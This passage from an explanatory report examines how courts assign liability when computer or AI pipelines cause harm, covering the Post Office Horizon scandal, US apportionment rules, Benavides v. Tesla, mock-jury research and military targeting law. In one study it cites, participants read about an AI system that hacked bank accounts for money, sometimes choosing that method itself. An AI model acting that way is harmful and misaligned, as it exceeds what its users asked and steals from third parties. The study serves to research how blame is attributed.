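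Reviewing the remaining convictions one by one would have taken years, so Parliament passed an Act in May 2024 that quashed them together. The Business and Trade Committee's *Letter from the Minister for Victims* (2026) reports that officials had assessed 1,002 people by December 2025, and that the Act had quashed at least one conviction for 611 of them. Many had several quashed. The Ministry of Justice's *Quashed convictions management information* (2025) counted 2,141 quashed convictions in March 2025, and another 101 people whose only relevant convictions the courts had overturned earlier. A separate Scottish law had quashed 64 more convictions by February 2026, according to the Scottish Government's *Post Office (Horizon System) Offences (Scotland) Act 2024 implementation*. The UK government's *Post Office Horizon financial redress data as of 31 July 2026* (2026) puts compensation at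 about £1.67 billion for more than 13,300 claimants. Many of these claimants had lost money but had never been convicted.

According to DIGIT, the government has blamed deliberate failures to examine and disclose evidence, and argues that changing the presumption would not stop a party from misleading a court. That is true, but the presumption made those failures much more damaging. If the Post Office had needed to prove that Horizon was working, it would have had to produce evidence about the system to win.

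The same presumption could lead a court to the wrong conclusion in the dosing case. If the nurse typed "44 lb" and the form recorded "44 kg", a court that assumed the form was working would blame the nurse. If it assumed the camera was working, it would conclude that the vial was in fact labelled 10 mg/ml.

### Reform of the presumption

Britain has not abolished the presumption, but the government asked for evidence on it in January 2025. PROBabLE Futures (2025), an academic project, proposed making prosecutors prove that software is reliable, with the closest scrutiny for complex probabilistic systems and less for simple, regulated devices.

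In March 2026, Baroness Chakrabarti proposed an amendment that would have removed the presumption. Computer evidence would have been admissible if nobody challenged it, if nobody reasonably could, or if the court was satisfied that it was reliable. Parallel Parliament's *Victims and Courts Bill Debate* (2026) records that she withdrew the amendment after the government offered to change the rules of criminal procedure instead. In the same debate, Lord Arbuthnot pointed out that France, Germany and India have stricter requirements for computer evidence and their criminal courts still function. He also asked for changes to the civil rules.

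The Criminal Procedure Rule Committee's *1 May 2026 minutes* (2026) warn of "potentially severe consequences" if every case required proof that a computer was working. Chakrabarti's amendment largely avoided that problem, because unchallenged evidence would have needed no proof. The committee approved a narrower draft for ministers to discuss with the peers involved. The draft would encourage compliance with the existing requirement to prove that information a person supplied to a computer was accurate, but would keep the presumption about the computer itself. Even this draft did not appear in the next set of amendments, the Criminal Procedure Rule Committee's *The Criminal Procedure (Amendment) (No. 2) Rules 2026* (2026), most of which took effect in October.

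### Whether presumptions are fair to firms

One objection to helping claimants is that some firms will pay for harm they did not cause. Mondaq's *Radical changes to Europe's product liability rules adopted* notes that under the new EU rules, a court can order disclosure on a merely "plausible" claim, and a "likely" defect can sometimes be enough for a presumption. Chambers' *Defective by design* gives the usual reply, that manufacturers know far more about their products than injured people do, which has long obstructed claims.

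Suppose there are 100 overdoses with missing images, and the camera misread a clear label in 40 of them, but nobody can tell which 40. Under the ordinary rule, each claim against the camera's developer has a 40% chance of being right, so all 100 fail and 40 families wrongly get nothing from the developer. If courts presumed that the camera was at fault and the developer could not rebut this, the developer would pay in all 100 cases, including 60 in which it had done nothing wrong. The ordinary rule makes fewer mistakes here, but they all fall on injured people.

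If the courts had the images, they could decide nearly all of the cases correctly. A presumption gives firms a reason to keep them, because an image that shows an illegible label is a good defence. Under the ordinary rule, a firm that expects some of its images to be embarrassing may be better off keeping none.

Kim warns that describing AI as an unexplainable black box can lead courts to overlook the human decisions behind it. A judge who assumes that every case about a language model is excessively difficult might never order a replay that would have found the cause. The parties should at least have to explain why a replay would not work before the court relies on that presumption.

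The argument for presumptions is also weaker when the defendant never controlled the missing record. If the camera's software deleted the image, its developer can fairly bear the doubt, because it could have designed the software to keep the image. But if the developer sent the image to the hospital and the hospital deleted it, the developer did not create the doubt. Article 10 makes no explicit exception for this case, so the developer might still have to pay unless the court took the hospital's deletion into account.

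## Dividing damages among those responsible

When a court finds more than one party responsible for a harm, it must decide how much each must pay and who bears the loss if one of them can't. Lawyers call this apportionment. In the United States, the jury usually assigns each party a percentage of the fault, and the judge applies the state's rules to convert the percentages into dollar amounts. The percentages reflect carelessness as well as causal contribution, so they need not match an investigator's Shapley shares.

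### When the injured person was also at fault

Suppose a delivery robot hits a cyclist who was riding at night without lights. Under comparative negligence, a court reduces the cyclist's damages by their share of the fault. Under contributory negligence, an older rule that a few states such as Maryland and Virginia still apply, a cyclist with any fault recovers nothing. (English lawyers also use the term "contributory negligence", but since 1945 English courts have reduced damages instead of refusing them.) Most states compromise by reducing damages up to a cut-off in the cyclist's share of the fault, then denying them entirely.

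| Rule | Cyclist 20% at fault | Cyclist 50% at fault | Cyclist 60% at fault |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Comparative negligence | $80,000 | $50,000 | $40,000 |
| Cut-off at 51% | $80,000 | $50,000 | $0 |
| Cut-off at 50% | $80,000 | $0 | $0 |
| Contributory negligence | $0 | $0 | $0 |

These rules matter most to people injured by a system they were using themselves, such as someone who ignores a chatbot's advice to see a doctor and follows its diet plan. The child in the dosing case did nothing careless, so the rules would not reduce the family's award.

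### Several and joint liability

Suppose the child's losses come to $1,000,000. The jury finds the hospital 45% at fault, which includes the nurse's carelessness, the camera's developer 15% and the planning model's developer 40%. The planning model's developer is insolvent and has no insurance. (To keep the arithmetic short, the integrator is not at fault here.)

Under several liability, each party owes only its own share. The hospital pays $450,000 and the camera's developer pays $150,000, so the family gets $600,000 and goes without the other $400,000. Under joint and several liability, the family can collect the full $1,000,000 from either solvent party.

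Some states use proportional reallocation, which divides the insolvent party's share among the others in proportion to their fault. The hospital takes on 45/(45 + 15), or 75%, of that share, and the camera's developer takes on 15/60, or 25%.

| Rule | Hospital owes the family | Camera's developer owes the family | Family receives |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Several liability | $450,000 | $150,000 | $600,000 |
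| Joint and several liability | Up to $1,000,000 | Up to $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 |
| Proportional reallocation | $750,000 | $250,000 | $1,000,000 |

If the missing $400,000 were split equally, the camera's developer would pay $350,000 and the hospital $650,000, which is $100,000 more for the developer than under a proportional split. Nguyen and colleagues reviewed these rules and found that American law rarely splits a shortfall equally. In *Paradise Valley Hospital v. Schlossman*, for example, a California court rejected an equal split between defendants who were 10% and 40% at fault, and raised their shares to 20% and 80%.

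Under joint liability, a party with 15% of the fault may have to pay for everything. That is the usual objection to it, but somebody has to bear the missing $400,000, and the family has no fault. This reply is weaker when the claimant was careless too. Suppose a claimant with a $300,000 loss is 20% at fault, a solvent defendant 10%, and an insolvent one 70%. The solvent defendant would owe $30,000 under several liability and $240,000 under joint liability. If the insolvent defendant's share is instead divided between the other two in proportion to their fault, the solvent defendant owes $100,000, because it has a third of their combined fault. That seems the fairest result, and a California appeal court upheld a similar two-to-one division in *Ambriz v. Kress* (1983).

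Other states impose joint liability only on defendants whose fault exceeds a threshold, often 50% or 51%. Nobody reaches that level in the dosing case, so the family would get $600,000. The outcome under a threshold rule also depends on who counts as one party. In *Spencer v. Johnson*, a Pennsylvania jury put 19% of the fault on an employee and 45% on the employer. The court added the two shares, and the total of 64% crossed the state's 60% threshold, which made the employer jointly liable.

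### Claims between the defendants

Joint liability protects the family but does not settle which firm finally bears the cost. A defendant that has paid more than its share can bring a contribution claim against the others.

If the family collects the full $1,000,000 from the camera's developer, that firm can sue the hospital. With reallocation, it should get $750,000 back. Without reallocation, the insolvent firm's share might fall entirely on whichever defendant the family chose to collect from. The hospital might owe the developer only its own $450,000, leaving the developer to pay $550,000 for 15% of the fault. If the family had collected from the hospital instead, the hospital would have recovered $150,000 from the developer and paid the remaining $850,000.

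Settlements complicate this further. Suppose the hospital settles early for $300,000 and the family then wins against the camera's developer under joint liability. Some courts subtract the amount the hospital paid, so the developer owes $700,000. Others subtract the hospital's share of the fault, so the developer owes $550,000 and the family ends up with $850,000. The US Supreme Court chose the share-of-fault method for maritime cases in *McDermott v. AmClyde* (1994). This method prevents a low settlement from increasing what another defendant owes, but a family that settles before anyone has analysed the trace takes a considerable risk of recovering less than its full damages.

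### Indemnities and caps

Firms can also agree in advance who will pay, for example through an indemnity, which is a promise by one firm to cover another's losses. Nguyen and colleagues regard the division of damages between a developer and a deployer as mainly a matter of contract, since both are usually companies that can negotiate. That is realistic for a large hospital group, but a small clinic may have no chance to negotiate a supplier's standard terms.

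An indemnity does not reduce what the family can claim, because the family never agreed to it. It only moves the cost afterwards, and how much it moves depends on the wording. Suppose reallocation leaves the hospital owing $750,000, and the camera's developer has promised to cover losses "to the extent that defects in the camera caused them". The hospital would probably get nothing more, because the developer is already paying for its own fault. A promise to cover "all claims arising from use of the camera" might shift the whole $750,000, but the hospital could still lose, because American courts usually want clear language before they make one firm pay for another's carelessness.

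Many contracts also cap a supplier's liability, for instance at a year's fees. If the cap is $100,000, even the broader promise leaves the hospital paying $650,000. An indemnity from the planning model's developer would be worth little now that the firm is insolvent. A careful hospital would therefore require its suppliers to carry insurance. It should also check what kind of claim an AI supplier's indemnity covers, because some of the best known, such as Microsoft's 2023 commitment to customers of its Copilot assistants, concern copyright and would not cover an overdose.

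### Rules in Colorado and the European Union

Colorado has an apportionment rule specifically for AI. According to Nguyen and colleagues, section 6-1-1707 of the 2026 law that replaced the state's AI Act divides liability between developers and deployers according to their relative fault. It applies to claims under the state's antidiscrimination law over important decisions that an automated system materially influenced. If a hiring tool unlawfully screened out older applicants, for example, a court could assign 70% of the fault to the developer that trained it and 30% to the employer that ignored the pattern in its results. The provision would not apply to the dosing case, because that case involves injury rather than discrimination.

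The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive is more generous to victims. Under Article 12, when two or more firms are liable under the Directive for the same damage, the victim can hold them jointly and severally liable. If both the pipeline and the camera were defective, the family could collect the full award from either the integrator or the camera's developer. National law governs the contribution claims that follow, except that an integrator cannot recover from a very small or small software firm that made a defective component if the integrator waived that right by contract.

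Under Article 13, a manufacturer's liability to the victim does not fall because a third party's act or omission also contributed to the damage. The nurse's wrong entry would therefore not reduce what the integrator owed the family, although the integrator might be able to recover part of it from the hospital under national law. Under several liability, by contrast, the integrator would owe nothing for the hospital's share.

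The victim's own fault, by contrast, can reduce or eliminate the award, as can the fault of anyone for whom the victim is responsible. The recitals give the example of a person who negligently fails to install an update that would have prevented the damage. The Directive does not set a percentage of fault at which a claim fails, so national courts will have to decide how much ignoring an update reduces a claimant's award.

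### *Benavides v. Tesla*

In *Benavides v. Tesla*, an American jury divided fault between a careless driver and an automated system. On the night of 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S in Key Largo, Florida, using Autopilot, a driver-assistance system, when he dropped his phone and bent down to look for it. The car ran a stop sign at about 62 mph and hit a parked Chevrolet Tahoe, killing Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, who was standing beside it, and seriously injuring her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

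No one doubted that McGee was careless. According to *Benavides v. Tesla*, a report by CarComplaints, he told police that anyone watching the road could have seen the junction clearly from at least 1,000 feet away. He had also kept a foot on the accelerator, which overrode the car's cruise control.

The plaintiffs argued that Autopilot was defective in three ways: it worked on roads it was not designed for, it did too little to keep drivers attentive, and its automatic braking ignored obstacles outside the car's lane. Tesla (2025) replied in a post-trial motion that no car sold in 2019 had all the features the plaintiffs wanted, and that McGee was the sole cause of the crash. Blaming the driver had worked for Tesla before, although the victims in Key Largo were bystanders. Marquette University Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects* recounts that the jury cleared the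 company in the first trial over a fatal Autopilot crash, in which the driver had been drinking.

On 1 August 2025, the jury found McGee 67% responsible and Tesla 33%. The law firm Hanson Bridgett (2025) reports the full losses the jury found, before reduction to Tesla's share.

| | Full loss | Tesla's 33% |
|---|---:|---:|
| Benavides Leon's estate | $59,000,000 | $19,470,000 |
| Angulo | $70,000,000 | $23,100,000 |
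| Total | $129,000,000 | $42,570,000 |

The jury added $200 million in punitive damages against Tesla alone, for a total of $242.57 million. Fortune (2025) reports that Tesla had earlier refused to settle for $60 million.

McGee had already settled with the plaintiffs and was not a defendant, but Florida lets juries assign fault to people who are not on trial. It has also abolished joint liability for most negligence and product claims. Tesla therefore did not owe the remaining $86.43 million, which was McGee's share, and the plaintiffs' only compensation for that share was the settlement. Under joint liability, Tesla could have owed the full $129 million, less a credit for what McGee paid.

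The percentages would have mattered even more if McGee had been the plaintiff. Marquette University Law School's *Jury Awards $242 Million in First Verdict Against Tesla* (2025) points out that most people killed in Autopilot crashes have been the drivers, and that a driver found 67% at fault would recover nothing in most states.

The jury's division of fault may also affect the punitive award. Florida generally caps punitive damages at three times compensatory damages, and Tesla argues that compensatory damages here means the amount left after subtracting McGee's share. That would make the cap 3 × $42.57 million, or about $127.7 million. If the cap were based on the full losses, it would be $387 million, well above the $200 million the jury awarded. Assigning 67% of the fault to McGee could therefore save Tesla about another $72 million, even though punitive damages are supposed to punish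 Tesla for its own conduct.

#### The recovered crash data

After the crash, the car packaged its Autopilot data and sent it to Tesla. The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida's *Sealed Order on Motion for Rule 37 Sanctions* (2025) describes how long it took the plaintiffs to get that data. They asked for crash data in May 2023. Tesla found camera video and diagnostic logs but said it had never received the full package. In August 2024, the plaintiffs obtained the car's computers from the Florida Highway Patrol. Their experts recovered the full package and discovered that Tesla had had a copy all along.

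The plaintiffs also said that log data Tesla had been slow to produce would show the car's radar detecting the Tahoe from more than 350 feet away. At 62 mph, that is nearly four seconds before impact. If they were right, the dispute was about what Tesla had designed the car to do after its radar detected the Tahoe.

The plaintiffs accused Tesla of trying to destroy the data and asked the judge, Beth Bloom, either to enter judgment against the company or to treat the defect as proved. Bloom refused in April 2025. She found negligence but not enough evidence of deliberate concealment, and noted that the plaintiffs still had three months to use the data before trial. She ordered Tesla to reimburse the related legal and expert costs.

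The jury heard about the missing data anyway. Tesla complains that Bloom ruled this evidence irrelevant to punitive damages only after the jurors had heard it, then let the plaintiffs argue in closing that it showed "consciousness of guilt". One of the plaintiffs' experts later told the press that she thought the jury had awarded punitive damages partly because of a cover-up. She was not in the jury room, so her opinion is weak evidence of the jurors' reasons. But jurors setting damages will plausibly have less sympathy for a company that says it has no record and turns out to have one.

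#### Later rulings

Bloom upheld the verdict on 20 February 2026, and Tesla appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court for Florida, Alabama and Georgia. Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla's $243M Autopilot crash verdict* reports that the attorneys general of those three states filed a brief in July asking the court to throw out the judgment or at least reduce the punitive award to three times Tesla's share of the compensation. Washington Legal Foundation's *WLF Asks Eleventh Circuit to Reverse Punitive Damages Award Against Tesla* (2026) argues that Tesla's conduct was not bad enough to justify punitive damages, and stresses that the jury held the driver primarily responsible. A coalition brief from the U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026) objects to requiring carmakers to adopt features that are not industry standard. The appeal was still pending in August 2026.

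### How people divide blame

One verdict cannot show how juries generally treat automated systems, so researchers have run experiments. The early ones involved self-driving cars, and their results differed. In a 2020 study by Edmond Awad and colleagues, people blamed the automated driver less than the human, much as the *Benavides* jury did, when the two shared control of a car and both made mistakes. Matija Franklin and colleagues later found that people blamed automated drivers more than human ones across the situations tested.

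More recent work suggests that much depends on how specific the human's instructions were. In *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, participants read about an AI system that hacked bank accounts to make money, then rated from 0 to 100 how much the user and the AI had each caused the losses.

| What the user and the AI decided | User's rating | AI's rating |
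|---|---:|---:|
| User chose the goal and the hacking | 82.0 | 62.2 |
| User asked for money; AI chose the hacking | 50.9 | 79.5 |
| AI chose both the goal and the hacking | 48.0 | 78.1 |

The AI's rating hardly changed between the last two rows, so participants seem to have cared mostly about who chose the harmful method. When the researchers swapped the roles, so that an AI gave the instruction and a human did the hacking, participants considered the human more of a cause than an AI that had done the same thing. In another version, the researchers split the system into a language model and the tool that acted on its output, and participants considered the tool more of a cause than the model.

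These are ratings of causation, and they add up to more than 100, so a court could not use them as shares of fault. But they suggest that when an agent chose the harmful method, a jury may excuse the user and blame the agent, which cannot pay the claimant.

#### Where the AI's share goes

Nguyen and colleagues tested what happens to that share by having the 36% of mock jurors who had blamed the AI divide the fault again without it. Each juror judged two of four accidents.

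In one accident, an editor put an author's confidential manuscript into an AI system, which leaked it. Three jurors all began by assigning 10% to the victim, 40% to the deployer, 35% to the user and 15% to the AI, but they then dealt with the AI's share differently.

| | Victim | Deployer | User | Absolute shift? | Proportional shift? |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---|---|
| Juror A | 10% | 55% | 35% | No | No |
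| Juror B | 12% | 47% | 41% | Yes | No |
| Juror C | 25% | 30% | 45% | Yes | Yes |

The absolute measure is based on the assumption that the deployer should take over all of the AI's fault, much as an employer answers for an employee. Juror A assigned the fault this way. Juror B moved 2 points to the victim and 6 to the user, which counts as a shift under this measure.

Under the proportional measure, everyone's expected share instead grows at the same rate, as when a court reallocates an insolvent defendant's share. If the AI's share was *a* and a party's original share was *s*, the party's expected new share is 100*s*/(100 − *a*). For the victim, that is 100 × 10/85, or about 12%. Juror B's answers match this pattern and show no shift. Juror C's do not, because the victim's share rose to 25% and the deployer's fell.

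Blame moved to the victim, the user or both in 71 of 97 records (73%) by the absolute measure and in 26 of 95 (27%) by the proportional measure. The proportional measure leaves out two records that had put all the blame on the AI, since they had no other shares to scale up. The lower figure is better evidence of a change of mind, since Juror B kept everyone's relative blame the same. Even that figure may be too high, because every participant learned that the AI could not bear fault, so there was no comparison group to show how much people revise their answers when simply asked twice.

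The important cases for compensation are those where blame moved to the victim. They made up 40 of the 97 records by the absolute measure but only 13 of the 95 by the proportional measure.

### What the jury findings imply for joint liability

Suppose the author in the manuscript case lost $100,000, the editor has no money, and comparative negligence applies. With several liability, the author collects $55,000 from the deployer under Juror A's division and $30,000 under Juror C's. With joint liability, the deployer must also cover the editor's share, so the author collects $90,000 under Juror A's division and $75,000 under Juror C's. Joint liability therefore protects the author when a juror shifts blame to an editor who cannot pay, but the author still collects $15,000 less under Juror C's division because Juror C also shifted blame to the author.

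Nguyen and colleagues propose joint liability for parties that carelessly deploy or use generative AI and together cause an indivisible harm. They cite Nevada and Oregon, which generally use several liability but make exceptions for some harms from hazardous substances.

Jurors might invent a little fault to make a rich company pay the whole award. To test this, the researchers explained joint liability to some participants and showed them how their percentages would change the payments. The deployer went from no fault to some in only two of 68 records. The estimated effect of explaining the rule was 0.6 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from −6.4 to 7.5, so the study cannot rule out a modest effect.

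When participants crossed a threshold, they rarely admitted that money was the reason. One raised the deployer's fault from 10% to exactly 51%, the level that triggered joint liability in that version. This participant had assumed that the deployer promised to keep the manuscript safe, although the description included no such promise. Across all four rules tested, explaining the rule made an outcome that favoured the victim 3.9 points more likely.

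The temptation could be stronger in a real trial. The researchers did not tell participants whether anyone was unable to pay, the fact most likely to make a juror want joint liability. Courts often keep that information from juries too, but jurors can guess that a technology company has more money than one of its users. A 2012 study by Eli Best and John Donohue also offers some evidence that real juries respond to cut-offs. It found that juries were less likely to put a victim's fault above 50% in states where doing so would defeat the claim.

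The proposal would also be awkward to apply to a pipeline that combines generative AI with other kinds. In the dosing case, the planning model is generative, but the camera's label reader may not be. The hospital might then be jointly liable with the insolvent developer and owe $850,000, while the camera's developer would owe only its own $150,000. The family would be fully compensated, but the hospital would bear the insolvent firm's entire share because the camera's software was not generative.

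## Who answers for an error in military targeting

Military targeting is also a pipeline in which analysts and sensors supply information, software combines it and a commander approves an attack. The civil rules on negligence, defects and damages mostly do not apply. International humanitarian law, which governs how armies fight, permits some attacks that kill civilians, and national courts often refuse to award damages even when an attack was a mistake.

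### What the law requires before an attack

Under the principle of distinction, armed forces may attack only combatants and military objectives. Article 52 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions, defines a military objective as something that contributes effectively to military action and whose destruction offers a definite military advantage "in the circumstances ruling at the time". A building's former military use is therefore not enough to make it a military objective. When in doubt about a place that civilians normally use, such as a school, the attacker must presume that it is civilian.

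Proportionality forbids an attack if the expected civilian harm is excessive compared with the expected military advantage. Bombing a large ammunition store may be lawful even if it is likely to kill a passing driver, but bombing one parked army truck in a crowded street probably would not be.

The duty to take precautions matters most when information is wrong. Article 57 of Additional Protocol I requires those who plan or decide on an attack to do everything feasible to verify that the target is not civilian. They must also choose weapons and methods that limit civilian harm, and take constant care to spare civilians. The United States has not joined the Protocol, but Just Security's *When Intelligence Fails*, a legal analysis of the 2026 strike on a school in Minab, Iran, treats these duties as customary law, which binds states even if they have not joined the treaty.

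Suppose an intelligence database still lists a building as an army depot three years after it became a food market, and a missile strike on the building kills 40 shoppers. The outdated entry also makes the proportionality assessment wrong, because planners who expect an empty depot will predict no civilian deaths. If they had weeks to prepare and a recent satellite image would have shown the stalls, checking the entry was feasible. If soldiers under fire from the building had two minutes to respond, checking may not have been feasible.

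### The US targeting cycle

American doctrine divides targeting into six phases. According to Klare's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (2026), Palantir's Maven Smart System helped with several of them in the 2026 war against Iran. The table's last column matches the functions Klare describes to the phases where they would be most useful.

| Phase | Who supplies and checks | Who approves | Where AI can enter |
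|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Objectives and guidance | Staff draft priorities and lawyers advise | Commander | Criteria for ranking targets |
| 2. Target development | Intelligence agencies supply data; targeting officers and lawyers check it | Commander or a delegate | Combining satellite, radar and other data; listing targets |
| 3. Capabilities analysis | Specialists estimate each weapon's effects and the civilian harm | Commander's senior staff | Suggesting munitions |
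| 4. Decision and force assignment | Staff present the options | Commander | Suggesting which unit should strike |
| 5. Planning and execution | The assigned unit plans the mission and rechecks the target | Unit commander, within orders | Suggesting a line of attack |
| 6. Assessment | Intelligence staff examine the damage | Commander, if another strike is needed | Reviewing damage reports; listing new targets |

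The Defense Intelligence Agency supplies target data, but Just Security argues that targeting officers, lawyers and the commander all share responsibility for verifying it. But several approvals can amount to a single check if everyone relies on the same database entry. If the entry wrongly labels a site an army depot, for example, a lawyer who relies on it will advise that the site is a lawful target, because army depots are.

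AI could make the second phase safer by comparing every entry with recent images and flagging the market stalls. But a tool that only copies the old label into a ranked list adds no evidence, and may make the entry look better supported than it is. The pace of the strikes also makes review harder. Klare cites a White House count of more than 13,000 targets struck in the first 38 days of the war, or about 340 a day. Officers can study fixed targets long before a war begins, but they need to check them again near the time of the attack because buildings change use.

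### What the commander could reasonably have known

Lawyers judge a targeting decision on the information available at the time, not on what investigators discovered later. The best-known precedent concerns Lothar Rendulic, a German general who ordered the destruction of homes and other property in northern Norway in 1944 because he expected Soviet forces to pursue him. They did not, but in 1948 an American military tribunal at Nuremberg acquitted him on that charge because of how the situation had appeared to him. (It convicted him of other crimes.)

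Under this standard, a bad input can excuse the person who acts on it. The commander who approved the strike on the market may not be at fault if the database was normally reliable, staff reported that they had recently verified the entry, and nothing suggested a change. But the commander is not excused if failing to verify the entry was itself a breach of Article 57. A commander who knew that nobody had checked the entry for years could not reasonably rely on it. A 98% confidence score from an AI tool would also do little to excuse a commander who knew that the tool ignored the age of its data.

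Lawyers disagree about whether a reasonable mistake breaks the law. As Just Security explains, under the American approach an attack is lawful if the attacker reasonably and in good faith believed the target was lawful. On a stricter reading, attacking a civilian building violates the principle of distinction whatever the attacker believed, and the mistake affects only who is culpable. The disagreement matters to victims because a state owes reparations only if it has broken the law.

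### Four levels of responsibility

| Level | What a claimant or prosecutor must establish | The strike on the market |
|---|---|---|
| State responsibility | The state's forces broke international law; no individual's intent is necessary | Likely, if planners could feasibly have checked |
| War crime | An individual acted with intent and knowledge | Unlikely, if everyone believed it was a depot |
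| Command responsibility | Subordinates committed a crime, and a commander who knew or should have known failed to act | Unlikely without an underlying crime |
| Dereliction of duty | A US service member knew or should have known of a duty and neglected it | Possible, if a particular officer skipped a required check |

State responsibility is usually the easiest to establish. Under Article 91 of the Protocol, a state is responsible for everything its armed forces do and may have to pay compensation for violations. But normally only another state can bring a claim, and an international court can hear it only if both states have accepted the court's jurisdiction.

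War crimes are much harder to prove. The Rome Statute, which created the International Criminal Court, covers "intentionally directing attacks against civilian objects", and Just Security concludes that even gross negligence would not be enough. Some courts have accepted a lower standard. In the *Galić* case (2003), about the siege of Sarajevo, the tribunal for the former Yugoslavia held that recklessness could be enough for the crime of attacking civilians. An officer who suspected that the depot had become a market, but approved the strike without checking, would be at greater risk of conviction under that standard.

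According to Just Security, command responsibility requires that a commander knew of the violation or consciously disregarded clear information about it. Article 28 of the Rome Statute applies that test to civilian superiors, while for military commanders it is enough that they should have known. The lower standard would make little difference here, because an honest mistake by subordinates is not a crime that a commander could have failed to prevent.

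Dereliction of duty, under Article 92 of the American military's criminal code, is a more realistic charge because it requires only negligence. However, it generally does not apply to civilian analysts or software companies, and it is hard to prove if twenty people each assumed that someone else had checked the entry. A conviction would also not compensate the victims.

### Rules for autonomous weapons

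In the market example, a person approved the attack. The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), or Directive 3000.09, defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further human intervention. The directive requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", and requires the people who authorise or operate these weapons to use appropriate care and follow the law of war. It does not ban any particular weapon. Senior officials must review autonomous weapons before development and before deployment, with some exemptions, such as supervised systems that defend crewed ships against incoming attacks.

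A tool that only recommends targets is not an autonomous weapon under this definition, so the directive's special review does not cover the whole pipeline. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, discusses treating the software that connects detection to attack as a weapon system in its own right, which would require a new definition.

On 5 June 2026, a presidential memorandum gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the directive and ordered annual reviews after that. According to the Office of Senator Ruben Gallego, the aim was to "eliminate unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment". Gallego warned that weaker safeguards could lead to friendly fire and civilian harm, as reported in DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026). The update was still pending in late July, according to Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous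 Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*. Whatever its new wording, the directive is internal policy, so a breach might support a dereliction charge but would not give victims a right to sue.

International talks have not produced binding rules either. JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that the 128 parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons met in Geneva in November 2026 but did not agree to negotiate a treaty. The campaign group Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported or were open to one, but decisions under the convention require consensus, and the United States and Russia were among those opposed. Government experts will draft an instrument in 2027 and 2028, and states will decide afterwards whether it should be binding.

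### Iran Air Flight 655

On 3 July 1988, the American cruiser USS *Vincennes* was fighting Iranian gunboats when an Iranian airliner took off from Bandar Abbas, an airport that military aircraft also used. The ship's sensor data was accurate, but the crew mistook the airliner for an F-14 fighter and decided to fire. They shot it down, killing all 290 people on board.

The ship had Aegis, a system that tracks aircraft by radar and displays them to the crew. The table compares the available data with the crew's conclusions, as described in Cox's *The Fog of War* (2018), a US Navy history.

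| | What the data indicated | What the crew concluded |
|---|---|---|
| Identification signal | The airliner sent a civilian signal | It was sending a military one |
| Altitude | Climbing | Descending |
| Schedule | A regular flight, 27 minutes late | No scheduled flight |

The military signal probably came from an F-14 on the ground. An operator had set the signal reader to the airport area, and it did not automatically follow the departing airliner.

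Cox attributes the altitude mistake to a change of track numbers. The captain, Will Rogers, asked about track 4474, the airliner's original number. Aegis had since given the airliner another ship's track number, 4131, and reassigned 4474 to an American jet that was descending elsewhere. Rogers therefore received accurate information about the jet instead of the airliner. If Cox is right, much of the responsibility for this error lies with the system's design, because it let the crew lose track of which aircraft a number referred to.

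The official inquiry had not found that explanation. Its report, Fogarty's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988), includes an endorsement by Admiral William Crowe, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. Crowe called the altitude report the most puzzling mistake. He found that Aegis had performed as designed and collected accurate data, and noted that its makers had never advertised that it could identify types of aircraft. He also recommended a clearer display that might show whether an aircraft was climbing or descending.

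Crowe blamed Iran most, calling its actions the "proximate cause" because it had started the gunboat battle and let an airliner fly into it. The airliner had also failed to answer repeated warnings. Crowe accepted that the crew had made mistakes but found nobody culpable, since Rogers had less than five minutes to decide. Nobody faced disciplinary action, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Iran Airbus Crash Tied to U.S. Errors*.

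In effect, Crowe applied a but-for test to each mistake. Without the F-14 label, he reasoned, the aircraft would still have been "unidentified assumed hostile", and Rogers would probably have acted the same way. He also doubted that the altitude report had been decisive. Even if no single mistake changed the outcome, the mistakes may have done so together, like the wrong weight and the misread label in the dosing case. If the crew had corrected every mistake, Rogers would have been told that the aircraft was a scheduled airliner, climbing and sending a civilian signal.

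Some evidence suggests that this would have mattered. The captain of a nearby frigate, USS *Sides*, saw that the aircraft was climbing and giving off no fighter radar signals, and concluded that it was civilian. He did not tell the *Vincennes* because he assumed that its better radar would give its crew better information.

Crowe's case against Iran is also open to dispute. Cox writes that the *Vincennes* had entered Iranian waters against standing orders, after a gunboat fired what was probably a warning burst near the ship's helicopter. The point at which an inquiry starts its account can therefore change who seems to have caused the harm.

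### *Koohi v. United States*

Relatives of some of the victims sued the United States for negligence and the makers of Aegis for design defects. The Ninth Circuit Court of Appeals rejected both claims in *Koohi v. United States* (1992).

People can sue the US government only where Congress has allowed it. The Federal Tort Claims Act allows many negligence suits, but not those arising from combatant activities "during time of war". Congress had not declared war on Iran, but the court held that significant armed conflict was enough. It read the same exception into a separate law on claims involving public ships. The exception applies whether or not the military acted carefully or hit its intended target.

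The makers of Aegis had no such immunity, but the court held that the exception also overrode the claims against them. It reasoned that neither the government nor its suppliers owe a duty of reasonable care to those against whom the military directs force, so even proof of a serious flaw in the display would not have helped the families.

The judges gave three reasons for not applying negligence law to combat. Fear of liability might make troops too cautious, it would be arbitrary to compensate only a few of war's many innocent victims, and Americans would not want to punish service members for acts meant to protect their own lives. These reasons apply much more strongly to the ship's crew than to a manufacturer that designed a display years earlier in an office. The United States later paid the victims' families $61.8 million without admitting liability, according to The Black Vault, an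 archive of declassified documents. That is about $213,000 for each person killed.

### The government contractor defence

Outside combat, military suppliers have a narrower defence. In *Boyle v. United Technologies* (1988), a Marine pilot drowned after a helicopter crash. His father argued that the escape hatch should have opened inward, but the government's contract required it to open outward. The Supreme Court held that a supplier is not liable for a design defect if the government approved precise specifications, the equipment met them, and the supplier warned the government of the design's dangers.

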